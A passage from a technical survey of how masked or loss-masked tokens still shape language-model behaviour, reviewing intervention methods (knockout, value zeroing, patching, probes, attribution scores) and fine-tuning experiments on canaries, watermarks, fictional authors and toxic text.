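In some newer models, masking attention leaves a second kind of trace. Ramesh (2026), in *Exact Record Omission in Delta Attention*, studied Kimi Linear, which has 7 ordinary attention layers and 20 layers that use delta attention. A delta attention layer doesn't store separate keys and values for each token. It keeps one matrix of fixed size per head and updates it at every token:

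$$M_t = M_{t-1} A_t + b_t .$$

Here $A_t$ fades and partly overwrites the old content, and $b_t$ adds new content. An attention mask can hide a record in the ordinary attention layers, but it can't block the record in the recurrent matrix, which has no separate entry for it.

Ramesh wrote 40 administrative texts, each with one record to delete (a distinctive code), three to keep, and 128 or 1,024 further tokens. After the model had processed a text, he applied one of several edits and asked the model for the code. He also compared the code's log probability per token with that in a run that had never included the record, and tested how well these probabilities alone could identify texts that had contained the record.

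| Edit | Exact answers out of 40 | Rise in log probability | Detection (AUC) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40 | 3.240 | 1.000 |
| Instruction to forget the record | 33 | 3.121 | 1.000 |
| Attention mask on the record | 0 | 0.486 | 0.740 |
| Attention mask and corrected matrices | 0 | 0.018 | 0.519 |
| Reprocessing the text without the record | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |

With the attention mask, the model never produced the code. But each token of the code was still, on average, about 1.6 times as probable as it would have been without the record. Someone who already suspected a particular code and could see the model's probabilities could do better than guessing. The test used only three fixed questions and a known candidate, so it doesn't show that anyone could extract an unknown code by chatting with the model.

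To correct the matrices, Ramesh saved the change the record had made to them, carried it forward through the later updates and subtracted it. This removed most of the trace that remained after masking, which suggests that most of it was in the recurrent matrices. But the mask also left unchanged the later tokens' entries in the ordinary attention layers and a short-term memory of recent tokens, and Ramesh did not measure their contributions separately.

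GPT-2 has no recurrent matrices, so this particular trace can't occur in it. But the correction also failed for a more familiar reason, which is that the record had changed how the model processed later tokens. In a separate test with 4,096 tokens after the record, the matrices differed by 4.5% from those of a run without it. Subtracting the saved change reduced this only to 4.4%, and nearly all of the remaining difference came from the changed processing of later tokens.

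## Interventions that test whether masked content is used

Swapping the signature and rerunning the model tests every route to the output at once, including those through relay tokens, but it doesn't show which route the content took. To find out, researchers block attention connections, erase value vectors, or copy vectors from one run into another. Each of these tests can mislead in a different way, and all of them require a measure of how much the output changed.

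### The size of an effect

Take one reply $y$ and score it twice, once with the original text $x$ and once after the intervention, written $\tilde x$. The drop in log-probability is

$$\Delta = \sum_t \big[\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid \tilde x, y_{<t})\big].$$

Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, use this measure for models that reason about images. Because the reply stays fixed, the sum equals the log of the ratio between the reply's two probabilities. If the assistant gives "Anna" a probability of 0.60 with her own signature and 0.15 with Mark's, the drop is ln 4, or 1.39. A fall from 0.0004 to 0.0001 also gives 1.39, although the model would almost never write the word in either case. It therefore helps to report the probabilities as well.

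The drop covers only the tokens in the chosen reply. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares all the probabilities at one position before ($p$) and after ($q$) the intervention:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_w p(w) \log \frac{p(w)}{q(w)}.$$

Suppose "Anna", "Mark" and "there" have probabilities of 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30 before the swap, and 0.15, 0.55 and 0.30 after it. The divergence is 0.66. It would be zero only if the two distributions were identical, so it detects changes in the probabilities of words that nobody thought to check. It doesn't show which words became more likely.

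### Replacing the span

Replacement changes only the span's tokens in the input. If the model's output clearly changes as a result, the model used the span by definition, so no internal test gives equally direct evidence.

Replacing a passage with an equally long one keeps the later tokens in place. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) instead deletes sentences from the input, and mentions placeholders as an alternative.

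*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) also objects that removing words produces inputs unlike any the model saw in training. The output may then change because the text is odd. Another person's complete signature looks much more natural than a gap or a row of placeholders, but it can still clash with the rest of the email, for example if the message begins "Anna here" and Mark signs it. Changing the name everywhere removes the clash, but then the experiment tests the name rather than the signature.

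Removing content from the context may have no effect because the model already knows it from training. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) compared how four removal-based methods ranked passages by importance before and after fine-tuning on some of the same material. In LLaMA 3 8B, agreement between the two rankings was 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings. Fine-tuning may also have changed the rankings for reasons other than the model learning the material.

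Trinh and colleagues call such scores unfaithful, because a passage that supports the answer can get a score near zero. That score is correct about removal, since the model would have given the same answer without the passage. But replacing the passage can give a different result. If the assistant has memorised Anna's Michigan address, deleting it from the signature may change nothing, while replacing it with an Ohio address may well change the reply.

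### Attention knockout

Attention knockout sets the mask term to $-\infty$ for chosen connections in a trained model, which makes their attention weights exactly zero. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) used it to study how models complete statements such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". The paper tested GPT-J and a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, each on about 1,200 statements that it completed correctly.

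"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" blocked the last position from attending to the subject of prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". The block applied to every head in a window of nine neighbouring layers in GPT-2 or five in GPT-J. When the window covered the middle to upper layers, blocking the subject ("Beats Music") lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60% (a log-probability drop of 0.92). Blocking the other words ("is owned by") lowered it by 35 to 45%, and this drop occurred when the window covered earlier layers. The models apparently bring information about the relation to the last position before information about the subject.

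A large drop when attention connections are blocked shows that the prediction depends on them. A small drop shows only that the last position doesn't need those connections in the blocked layers, because the content may already have reached it in a lower layer or may still arrive through other tokens that relay it, a leak that Geva and colleagues acknowledge.

They also translated the vector at the subject's last token into its 50 closest vocabulary words. In the upper layers, nearly half of these words were associated with the subject, which shows how much a single token can carry. The last token of a signature could collect content in the same way, so the block should cover the whole signature and not only the name.

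Blocking every later position in every layer and head closes all these routes, but it disturbs the model more, and the result no longer shows which routes the content took.

The strength of an intervention also matters, because a weak one could make it seem that a component contributes nothing when it does. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) examined how Qwen and DeepSeek models recall facts. An older method of severing the attention modules did not suppress their influence enough, so the study blocked the modules' outputs outright and confirmed that early attention layers contribute to recall.

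### Zeroing value vectors

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduced value zeroing, which replaces a token's value vectors with zeros and leaves all queries and keys unchanged. The study argues that changing a token at a layer's input is a poor way to measure its contribution there, because this also changes the queries and keys, and therefore the attention weights on other tokens.

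The experiments used sentences such as "The pictures of Martha [blank] not disgust Anne", where only "pictures" determines whether the missing word is "do" or "does". BERT chose correctly 96% of the time, so it must have been using such cue words. But raw attention from the blank identified the cue words less accurately than random scores did. Value zeroing identified them better than any other method tested, in every layer.

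The original method measures the cosine distance between a layer's output vectors with and without the token's value. A large distance shows that the token changed the vector, but later layers may not use the change. Zeroing the signature's values for all later positions and measuring the change in log-probability would test whether the model uses the signature.

Setting the signature's value vectors to zero doesn't fully cut off its content, because its keys still depend on that content. For example, a head might give 0.6 of its attention to the signature when it is Anna's and 0.4 when it is Mark's. With the values zeroed, the head still copies more from the rest of the email in Mark's case, so the output can differ between the two.

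Value zeroing and knockout also affect a head's output differently. Suppose a head gives 0.6 of its attention to a signature with value (1, 0), 0.3 to a greeting with value (0, 1) and 0.1 to a comma with value (0, 0). The table also includes a third intervention, which replaces the signature's value with (0.5, 0.5), taken from a run with another signature.

| Intervention | Weights on signature, greeting and comma | Head output |
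| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | (0.6, 0.3) |
| Block the signature before the softmax | 0, 0.75, 0.25 | (0, 0.75) |
| Set the signature's value to zero | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | (0, 0.3) |
| Use the other signature's value | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | (0.3, 0.6) |

Knockout more than doubles the greeting's contribution, so a changed reply may be due to the greeting. Value zeroing keeps that contribution at 0.3 but shortens the head's output from 0.67 to 0.30, perhaps to a length that never occurs in ordinary text. Setting the weight to zero after the softmax, without rescaling the others, has exactly the same effect. Substituting a real value vector avoids both problems but tests only the difference between the two signatures.

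When a loss-masked prompt contains the attention sink, value zeroing is the gentler choice, because the sink's value vector is already short.

### Activation patching

Activation patching extends the idea of borrowing to any internal vector. The experimenter runs the model on two texts, such as the email with Anna's signature and the same email with Mark's, and saves the vectors from the first run. During a second pass over Mark's version, a vector from Anna's run replaces its counterpart at one layer and position. If $s$ is the log-probability of "Anna" minus that of "Mark", the recovered share of the effect is

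$$R = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{Mark}}}{s_{\text{Anna}} - s_{\text{Mark}}}.$$

A value near 1 means the patched vector is enough to restore the original prediction. A value near 0 means it isn't enough alone, though the model may still need it along with others. Patching in the other direction, from Mark's run into Anna's, tests whether the prediction survives without the original vector.

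Geva and colleagues contrast knockout with causal tracing, an earlier form of patching that perturbs the input tokens and then restores internal vectors. Tracing shows where the information is located, while knockout shows which connections carry it. For the assistant, patching could find a blank line that holds the address, and knockout could then show that the last position gets the address from that line.

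The meaning of a high score depends on where the patch is made. The vector at the predicting position after the last layer determines the whole prediction, so patching it gives $R = 1$ for any pair of texts. Patching a residual stream vector also carries over everything else that differs between the runs. If Anna's signature is formal and Mark's is casual, the vector may restore the formal tone along with the name, so it's best for the two texts to differ in only one detail.

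Patched vectors come from real runs, so they are more natural than zeros. But patching can still create a combination that no real text would produce, such as a vector from Anna's email at one position and vectors from Mark's everywhere else.

### Probes

A probe can't show that the model uses information, because it doesn't change anything in the model. It learns its own weights for reading a vector, and the model's later layers may read that vector differently. In GPT-2 small, a head's value matrix reduces 768 coordinates to 64, so the head copies nothing from at least 704 independent directions. A probe could still read a code from one of those directions, but the model would use the code only if some other part of the model read that direction and carried the code to the output.

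Eggen and colleagues build on a method that separates the two questions. A linear classifier first finds the direction $v$ that best distinguishes vectors with a property from vectors without it. If $g$ stands for the rest of the network and $h$ for the vector, the sensitivity of the output to that property is

$$S = \nabla g(h) \cdot v .$$

The classifier's accuracy measures how well the property is encoded, and the derivative $S$ measures how the output responds to a small step along the direction. $S$ is closer to a test of use, but it may be near zero where a larger step would change the answer. The direction may also be correlated with some other property that the model uses instead. The usual summary counts only how often $S$ is positive, so a score of 0.9 can come from effects too small to matter.

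### Compensation by other parts of the model

Suppose two heads both copy "Anna" into the reply. Blocking either one alone might lower the probability of the name from 0.60 to 0.58, while blocking both might lower it to 0.15. Someone who tested the heads one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

Parts of a model that are normally inactive can also take over. *Interpretability in the Wild* describes "backup" heads in GPT-2 small that start copying a name when the experimenters disable the heads that usually do so. In *Artifacts and Attention Sinks*, Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025) saw similar behaviour in image models. When they masked the strongest attention sink, another token became a sink in its place, and masking that token produced another sink.

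If blocking one head has no effect, that is only weak evidence that the masked content is unused. It helps to block groups of heads, and to block all heads at a position before testing individual ones. If blocking all of them has no effect, looking for a single head that matters there is probably pointless.

### How well attention predicts the effect of blocking

With enough interventions, researchers can test how well attention weights predict influence. ContextCite and its successors use two scores for this. One, the top-5 drop, is the fall in the response's log-probability after removing the five sources a method ranks highest. A source can be a sentence, a single token or, in Kang and colleagues' work, an image region.

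The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests the whole ranking of sources. The experimenter removes many random subsets of the sources and, for each one, predicts the outcome by adding up the scores of the sources that remain. The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities, so a score of 1 means the predictions put the probabilities in the correct order.

ContextCite runs the model on a few dozen random subsets of the sources and, without using attention, fits a linear model in which most sources have no effect. This works because a generated statement usually depends on only a handful of sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences. The researchers compared ContextCite with the attention each source received, averaged over all heads and layers. This average did nearly as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but quite poorly on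 Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft. A good result in one model is therefore not a reason to trust averaged attention in another.

Averaging treats all heads as equally informative. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, dropped this assumption in a method called AT2, which gives each head a learned coefficient:

$$\text{score}(S) = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(S).$$

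Here $A_{\ell h}(S)$ is the attention share of source $S$ for head $h$ in layer $\ell$, averaged over the positions that generate the response. Learning the coefficients took about 64,000 passes through the model, with random sets of tokens blocked 32 times in each of 2,000 examples. Scoring a new text then takes less than half as long as a single pass.

AT2 performed about as well as fitting a separate linear model to each text using many ablations, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention again did poorly. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked nearly as well as ones learned from the task itself. So attention contains a good deal of information about what blocking a source would do, but only some heads provide it. For a question about a football player's shortest field goal, one head in layer 19 attended to the distances of his three goals, while two others attended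 to unrelated words.

Kang and colleagues adapted the idea to models that read images. They blocked all attention to an image region in every layer and measured how the probability of the generated text changed. The table gives the exact scores they published, averaged over five kinds of task.

| Method | LDS, Qwen3-VL-8B | Top-5 drop, Qwen3-VL-8B | LDS, GLM-4.1V-9B | Top-5 drop, GLM-4.1V-9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
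| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Average attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Gradient with respect to the image | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Learned weight for each head | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.98 |

Random scores probably reach an LDS of 0.31 because blocking more regions does more damage, and adding up positive scores, even random ones, partly counts how many regions remain. If so, the 0.40 for average attention is a much weaker result than it seems, since it is only 0.09 above the score for random numbers. The top-5 drops are easier to interpret. A drop of 0.29 means that the text became about 25% less probable, and a drop of 1.00 means about 63% less probable.

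These figures are for image regions in models of 8 and 9 billion parameters, so they are at best a rough guide to signatures in GPT-2. But the method is easy to transfer, because GPT-2 small would need only 144 coefficients and the ablations would take little compute.

Learned head weights give a score that is a weighted sum of direct attention from the response to the source. This score has two limits for masked spans. It predicts the effect of knockout, including any effect of redistributed attention, so a high score need not mean that the model uses the content. The score will also be close to zero if direct attention is close to zero everywhere and relay tokens carry the content.

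Mihaila also trains a model on attention patterns, but to predict which words human annotators would mark as justifying the label. The model, a small network called ExpNet, takes 24 numbers per word from BERT's last layer, which are the attention weights from the classification token to the word and from the word back to it in each of the 12 heads. On tasks left out of its training, ExpNet agreed with human annotators better than 13 other methods, with F1 scores of 0.398 to 0.473 against 0.350 to 0.396 for the best competitors.

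These scores measure agreement with people. For two of the three tasks, the training labels came from another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Mihaila defends the choice of target by citing the weaknesses of removal tests, such as unnatural inputs and compensation. Those weaknesses are real, but an annotator's opinion is still not evidence of how BERT made its decision. If BERT classified a hateful post correctly because of its unusual punctuation, training would still reward ExpNet for pointing to the insult.

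Much of this work is about saving computation. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026), for instance, studies how few model calls are enough to approximate the effect of leaving out each passage. Computation is of little concern when the loss-masked span is already known, because testing one swap takes only two passes through a small model. Attention weights are more useful after the swap, for choosing which heads to test.

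### A test with a four-digit code

Suppose the loss-masked signature contains a door code, "4 8 2 1", and a later message ends with "As in your signature, the door code is". GPT-2's tokenizer gives each digit its own token because the digits are separated by spaces. A second version of the thread is identical except that the code is "7 3 5 0". The codes should be random and absent from the training data, so that the model can't have memorized them, and they shouldn't appear anywhere else in the thread. About 200 such pairs with different wording would be a reasonable start, half for choosing attention heads and half for testing them.

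**Swap the code and record the output.** The first digit is the cleanest measurement, because later digits also depend on the digits already in the reply. Let $s$ be the log-probability of "4" minus that of "7" at the end of the thread. The effect of the code is

$$U = s(\text{4821}) - s(\text{7350}).$$

If the code has no effect on the model's predictions, $U$ is exactly zero, even if the model generally gives one digit a higher probability than the other. If in each version the model gives the digit from the signature a probability of 0.80 and the other digit 0.02, then $s$ is 3.69 in one version and −3.69 in the other, so $U$ is about 7.4.

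The KL divergence between the model's output distributions for the two versions is also worth recording, because the code might affect the output without appearing in it. The divergence from swapping an irrelevant four-digit number, such as an order number in the body of the email, is a useful baseline.

To locate the heads involved, we can take the run with 7350, replace one head's output at the last position with its output from the run with 4821, and compute the recovered share $R$. Testing all 144 heads takes 144 passes per pair. If five heads stand out, comparing them with the five heads that have the largest attention share on the code shows whether attention alone would have found them. A head with a high $R$ but little attention to the code is probably reading a relay token.

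For the other half of the pairs, the next step is to block attention to the code in both versions and compute $U$ again. The numbers below are invented to show how direct copying would differ from a relay.

| Attention to the code that is blocked | $U$ if heads copy it directly | $U$ if relay tokens carry it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Five random heads, last position | 7.3 | 7.4 |
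| The five chosen heads, last position | 1.5 | 7.2 |
| All heads, last position | 0.4 | 6.8 |
| All heads, every later position | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row must be zero, apart from rounding error, because the two versions then give identical predictions. Any other value means the script has missed a connection. If $U$ stays at 5 when the five chosen heads are blocked but falls close to zero when all heads at the last position are blocked, other heads also carry information from the masked content or compensate for the blocked heads.

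**Restoring the heads' outputs by patching.** A fall in $U$ could still mean that the block damaged the model's ability to copy anything. To check, we can keep the complete block from the bottom row, so that no later token can read the code, and insert the five heads' saved outputs from the unblocked run with 4821. If "4" becomes likely again, these outputs are enough to supply the digit. Inserting the outputs from the run with 7350 should make "7" likely instead. If both insertions change the prediction in the same way, they have repaired the damage without supplying the code.

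If $U$ is near zero in the loss-masked assistant, the model may simply be too small to follow the prompt. Researchers should therefore also run the same threads through the model before fine-tuning and through a copy fine-tuned without the loss mask. If $U$ is near zero in those models as well, the prompt is too hard to test whether the loss-masked model uses the code.

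## What experiments on loss-masked training have found

In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, OpenAI researchers Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) ran a test much like the one with the door code. They fine-tuned models on input-response pairs, with a loss mask on the whole input. Some of the pairs were canaries, which are invented records that each contain a random code. The response always included the code, so the model was trained to predict it there. In some runs, the loss-masked input also contained the code. In others, they removed the code from the input and put "[redacted]" in its place.

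### Swapping a code in the masked input

One of the models was GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with 20 billion parameters, which was trained to sort bank customers' questions by topic. Each of its 64 canaries was a question with a customer's name and a four-digit reference number added, and the correct response repeated both. Another model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reads images, and its canaries were screenshots containing a longer code that it had to type out.

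After training the models with the code visible, the researchers replaced the code in the input and changed nothing else. GPT-OSS-20B wrote the new code every time, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so 91.2% of the time. This intervention directly meets the counterfactual definition of use, because changing input tokens that never had a loss changed the output.

The researchers then hid the code to find out whether the models had memorised it. They ranked the true code among $N$ candidates by the probability the model gave it, and converted its rank $r$ into a score called exposure:

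$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 N - \log_2 r .$$

A model with no information about the codes has a median exposure of about 1, because half of the true codes rank in the top half by chance.

| Model | Code in the training input | Appearances of each canary | Median exposure | Maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Visible | 64 | below 1.2 | 13.29 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Redacted | 16 | 13.29 | 13.29 |
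| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Visible | 128 | 1.39 | 14.29 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Redacted | 4 | 14.29 | 14.29 |

The models had repeatedly produced the visible codes correctly in training, but they could barely tell them from random ones once the codes were no longer in the input. On the gradient account, this is because a model that can copy the code from the input has a loss close to zero on it, which leaves little gradient to connect the code with the customer's name. When the code is redacted from the input, the model can lower that loss only by memorising the code. The masked tokens therefore affected what the model learned about the tokens it was trained to predict.

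Disguising the codes in the input gave intermediate results. In a simpler task, rewriting emails, the researchers wrote some codes in binary and others as a chain of fruit names, where each fruit stood for the sum of a digit and the one before it. The input still determined the code, but working it out was harder than copying it, and the Qwen3 models memorised more. Binary codes in the screenshots also led to intermediate exposure, at least up to 16 appearances.

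For the email assistant, this suggests that when a phone number appears in a loss-masked thread and again in a scored reply, the model mostly learns to copy phone numbers. Redacting the number only from the thread would be worse for privacy than leaving it in both places.

The copying result has two limits as evidence about loss masks. First, training directly rewarded copying the code, while signatures in real emails rarely help as much in predicting the next message. Second, these models could probably copy a number from a prompt before this training, so the swaps show that the finished models use loss-masked content, but not that masked training taught them to.

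### A masked phrase that predicts a watermark

Kosireddy and Lucas tested a connection that GPT-2 can't have learned before fine-tuning. In two experiments, they fine-tuned the 125-million-parameter version on emails from Enron, an American energy company.

In the first experiment, the researchers replaced the closing lines of 100 emails with the same invented signature, 59 tokens long, and applied the loss mask to it. In the second, they inserted a fixed phrase of three common words at a random place in 100 emails, and ended each of those emails with a sentence that begins "WATERMARK". Developers use such pairs of phrase and sentence to recognise their own models. The loss mask in this experiment covered only the three-word phrase, so the model was still trained to predict the watermark sentence.

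They then generated 100 texts from each model for each test.

| What the text contained | Prompt | Epochs | No loss mask | Loss mask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The signature, word for word | Its opening lines (11 tokens) | 3 | 100% | 0% |
| The signature, word for word | A single space | 3 | 47% | 0% |
| The signature, word for word | A single space | 1 | 15% | 0% |
| The watermark | The three-word phrase | 3 | 75% | 89% |
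| The watermark | The three-word phrase | 1 | 14% | 33% |

The signature results are about the target role, because each signature came at the end of its email. The fall to zero is impressive, but it covers only exact copies, so a text with the right phone number and the wrong street would have counted as a success for the mask. Zero out of 100 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

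In the watermark experiment, the loss never included the phrase, but after three epochs the model wrote the watermark in 89% of texts that began with the phrase. This behavioural evidence suggests that the model had learned to use the masked phrase in its context as a cue for the watermark.

But Kosireddy and Lucas don't report how often the model wrote the watermark without the phrase. That rate might not be small, because in the signature experiment 100 altered emails were enough for the unmasked model to produce the signature from a blank prompt 47% of the time. If the watermark also appeared 47% of the time without the phrase, the phrase would account for only 42 of the 89 percentage points. They could have measured this rate by prompting the model with three other common words.

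It is also odd that the watermark appeared more often with the loss mask than without it. Chance in sampling the texts probably doesn't explain this, because the difference is 19 points after one epoch, with a standard error of about 6, and 14 points after three epochs, with a standard error of about 5. But these errors cover only the sampling of texts from two finished models. Kosireddy and Lucas report no repeated training runs, and fine-tuning the same model twice with different random seeds could also produce a gap.

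They suggest that the gap may come from the settings or the small samples, or that the phrase was easier to learn because it was much shorter than the signature. The phrase's length can't explain the gap, since it was the same with and without the mask. The gap would also fit the guess, based on the work of Monea and colleagues, that masked tokens get vectors that work better as context, but one unrepeated comparison is weak evidence for it.

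### Facts attached to a masked name

*Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* reports a fine-tuning experiment in which the model had to give more than a fixed response. It uses TOFU, a dataset of questions and answers about invented authors. The researchers trained OLMo 1B, an open model with a billion parameters, on the answers alone, masking the loss on the authors' names. In one answer, Evelyn Desmet was raised by a counsellor and a professor, so her books often explore how people think. At test time the model got the questions, which contain the names, and another model, GPT-4o, judged its replies.

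| Training | Replies that contain an author's name | Fully correct | At least partly correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None on TOFU | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Ordinary loss on the whole answer | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Loss mask on names | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Unlikelihood loss on names | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

The rows for the trained models are averages over three runs. The model trained with the loss mask gave fully correct answers about six times as often as the untrained model. Answering a question about a particular author should require connecting the name with that author's facts, and the name appeared in training only as context. This is behavioural evidence that the model used the masked tokens. Because the authors are fictional, the model must have learned these facts during masked training.

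The masked model still learned less than the model trained with the ordinary loss. Word order may be part of the reason. In the Desmet answer, her parents' professions come before her name, so the name can't help predict them. The ordinary loss at least trains the model to predict the name from the professions, and a loss mask removes that training too.

However, the model may have relied on other words in the question instead of the name. When asked what kind of reviews critics had given Jaime Vasquez's works, the masked model replied that they had praised his meticulous research and unique perspective, almost exactly as in the training answer. If few other answers in the dataset are about reviews, the word "critics" might be enough to find this one. Asking the same question about another author would distinguish between the two explanations, but the paper reports no such test. The model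 probably used the names, given its better-than-baseline score, but this isn't certain.

The first column of the table shows that the masked model almost stopped repeating names, even though each question had just supplied one. It wrote "she" or "he" instead, or left out the subject, and still answered many of the questions. Likewise, the email assistant may have used the signature even if its replies never mention the sender's name.

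### Errors that do harm without a loss

Yuan and colleagues instead measured the harm that wrong tokens do as context. They took text in which a language model had replaced about a tenth of the words with plausible but wrong ones, and assumed the developer knows exactly which words were replaced. Then they compared two remedies in GPT-2 and SmolLM2, a family of small open models.

The first remedy was a loss mask on every wrong word. The second kept the loss everywhere and marked the wrong words in the input. If $e(z_i)$ is the embedding of token $z_i$, the vector at its position started instead as

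$$h_i = e(z_i) + s\, r_{m_i},$$

where $r_0$ and $r_1$ are two learned vectors, one for reliable tokens and one for unreliable ones, and $s$ sets the strength of the mark (0.5 in the reported runs). When they tested the model on clean text, they marked every token as reliable.

They expressed each result as the share of the damage that the remedy undid:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{L_{\text{corrupted}} - L_{\text{remedy}}}{L_{\text{corrupted}} - L_{\text{clean}}} .$$

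Here each $L$ is a trained model's loss on clean text it hadn't seen. Suppose the loss is 3.00 after training on clean text and 3.20 after training on corrupted text. A remedy that lowers it to 3.12 recovers 40% of the damage, and one that raises it to 3.22 recovers −10%.

| Remedy | GPT-2 | SmolLM2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss mask on the wrong words | −13% | −0.3% |
| Mark on the wrong words in the input | 39% | 41% |

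On GPT-2, the loss mask did better than no remedy on only 17% of the test passages, while the mark did better than no remedy on 97%.

This is strong evidence for the context role because the two remedies used the same labels on the same words. The loss mask removed every wrong word as a target, but the damage stayed. With the mark, the model still had to learn to predict every wrong word, and the mark could not make that easier because the model predicts each word before reading it or its mark. The mark could only help with predicting later words. Presumably the model learned to rely less on the marked words for those predictions.

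The loss mask removed about a tenth of all targets without replacing them, so the model had less to learn from. This may explain why GPT-2 ended up slightly worse than with no remedy. The mask's failure alone therefore wouldn't prove that the harm came through the context, but the success of the mark makes that conclusion hard to avoid.

These experiments changed the training text and measured the model's loss on new text. They show that tokens excluded from the loss still affect what a model learns, but not whether a trained model uses a particular masked span when it writes a reply, which is the company's question.

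It also doesn't mean that masked text is usually harmful. In a separate experiment with the largest SmolLM2 model (1.7 billion parameters), Yuan and colleagues chose replacement words that either suited the text after them or did not. If a replacement suited the text after it, making it fit the preceding text better reduced the damage it did as context; otherwise, a better fit increased the damage. A genuine signature suits its thread, so learning to use it should usually improve a model's predictions.

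Yuan and colleagues had a frozen GPT-2 model continue a human text for 32 tokens, then switched back to the original text. The loss on the first human token rose by 8.7 to 9.6, depending on the decoding method. After 32 random tokens, it rose by only 6.4. The fluent passage evidently influenced the next prediction, and hurt it more than random tokens did. Masking the loss on machine-written passages in the training data stops a model from learning to write them, but the passages can still affect how it learns to continue them.

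Other researchers have also marked text instead of hiding it. Yuan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ye and colleagues, in which masking the loss on wrong steps in mathematical reasoning proved unnecessary if the input marked those steps as wrong. They also cite *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) as an example of training a model with tags on hazardous text. That paper applies the idea to knowledge with both harmless and dangerous uses. Both belong with the mark in the table above. A tag works through the context, so it can help only if the model uses it when predicting later tokens.

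### What probes add

The main experiment in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* concerns toxic text. The researchers took OLMo 1B shortly before the end of its original training and replaced about 5% of the text in the last 4 billion tokens with Reddit posts that OLMo's developers would have filtered out. They then completed the training on this modified text. A classifier scored each sentence for toxicity, and the loss mask covered the sentences it rated as definitely toxic (34 million of the 212 million Reddit tokens) or possibly toxic (81 million).

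In one study, researchers measured understanding by training a linear probe on the model's last layer to tell toxic comments from harmless ones. They measured generation by having the model continue 2,000 prompts and scoring the results with Perspective, an automatic toxicity rater. They repeated each kind of training three times.

The original OLMo 1B produced the least toxic text but had the worst probe score. Training on all the Reddit posts with the ordinary loss improved the probe score but made the model's writing much more toxic. The loss mask and the unlikelihood loss each did better than the ordinary loss on both measures. This pattern remained after the researchers trained all the models to follow instructions.

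One group of models was trained on only the harmless Reddit sentences, and the probe improved no more than it would have without any Reddit text. The loss-masked models were trained to predict those same sentences, but they could also read the toxic ones without having to predict them. The difference in the probe's results must therefore come from the toxic sentences, so reading text as context, without a loss on it, changed the models' internal vectors in a useful way.

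Like any probe result, this shows that the model encodes information about toxicity, but not whether it uses it. The probe was also applied to the output of the last layer, which the model uses only to predict the next token and which attention at later positions can't access. The result therefore shows that the information is available for that prediction, but the probe doesn't examine the keys and values from which a later token would have to get it.

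Even with the loss mask, more toxic training text led to more toxic output in shorter runs with 20 to 320 million toxic tokens, though the increase was much smaller than with the ordinary loss. This may be because the classifier missed some toxic sentences, so the model still learned to predict them. The model may also have picked up some of the tone from harmless replies to toxic posts.

Kosireddy and Lucas have since examined the internals of their own kind of model. The programme of PrivateNLP's *Seventh Workshop on Privacy in Natural Language Processing* (2026) lists their talk *Loss Masking Under the Hood* on 3 July 2026. Yuan and colleagues cite the paper for the finding that "the masked identity remains encoded in the hidden states".

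A probe that identifies a masked token adds more evidence at some positions than at others. At the masked token's own position, the residual stream starts with the token's embedding, so a probe should be able to identify the token in almost any transformer, however it was trained. Identifying it from a later position would be more informative, because only attention could have carried the token's identity there.

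### Loss masks compared with removal

Comparing a loss-masked model with one trained on the same text with the masked tokens removed is a better way to measure those tokens' effect as context than comparing it with an unmasked model. If the loss-masked model has learned more, or predicts the surrounding text better, the visible tokens are responsible. The comparison with an unmasked model can't isolate this effect, because the tokens are visible to both models.

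Rathi and Radford ran the largest version of this comparison discussed here. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters from scratch on educational web pages and used a classifier to find the medical tokens.

The best-known result from these experiments is for removal, where placeholders replace medical tokens in the training data. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained this way was as bad at predicting medical text as an ordinary model trained with less than a 7,000th of the computation. Leaving out whole medical documents had a far weaker effect, equivalent to a factor of about 30. These results show how well removal works, but they do not show what loss-masked tokens contribute as context, because a removed token has no content to contribute.

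Rathi and Radford also point out that loss on medical text can be a misleading test of a loss-masked model's medical knowledge, because the mask stops the model from reducing that loss. The model could score badly and still make good use of medical words in a question. They therefore gave their largest models multiple-choice exams and had them answer health questions in their own words. They had also tried the exams on smaller models, but even those trained on unfiltered text did too poorly for a meaningful comparison.

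The same mistake is possible with the signatures in the Enron emails. A model that never writes a signature has not learned signatures as targets, but it may still use them as context. Testing that requires putting a signature in the input.

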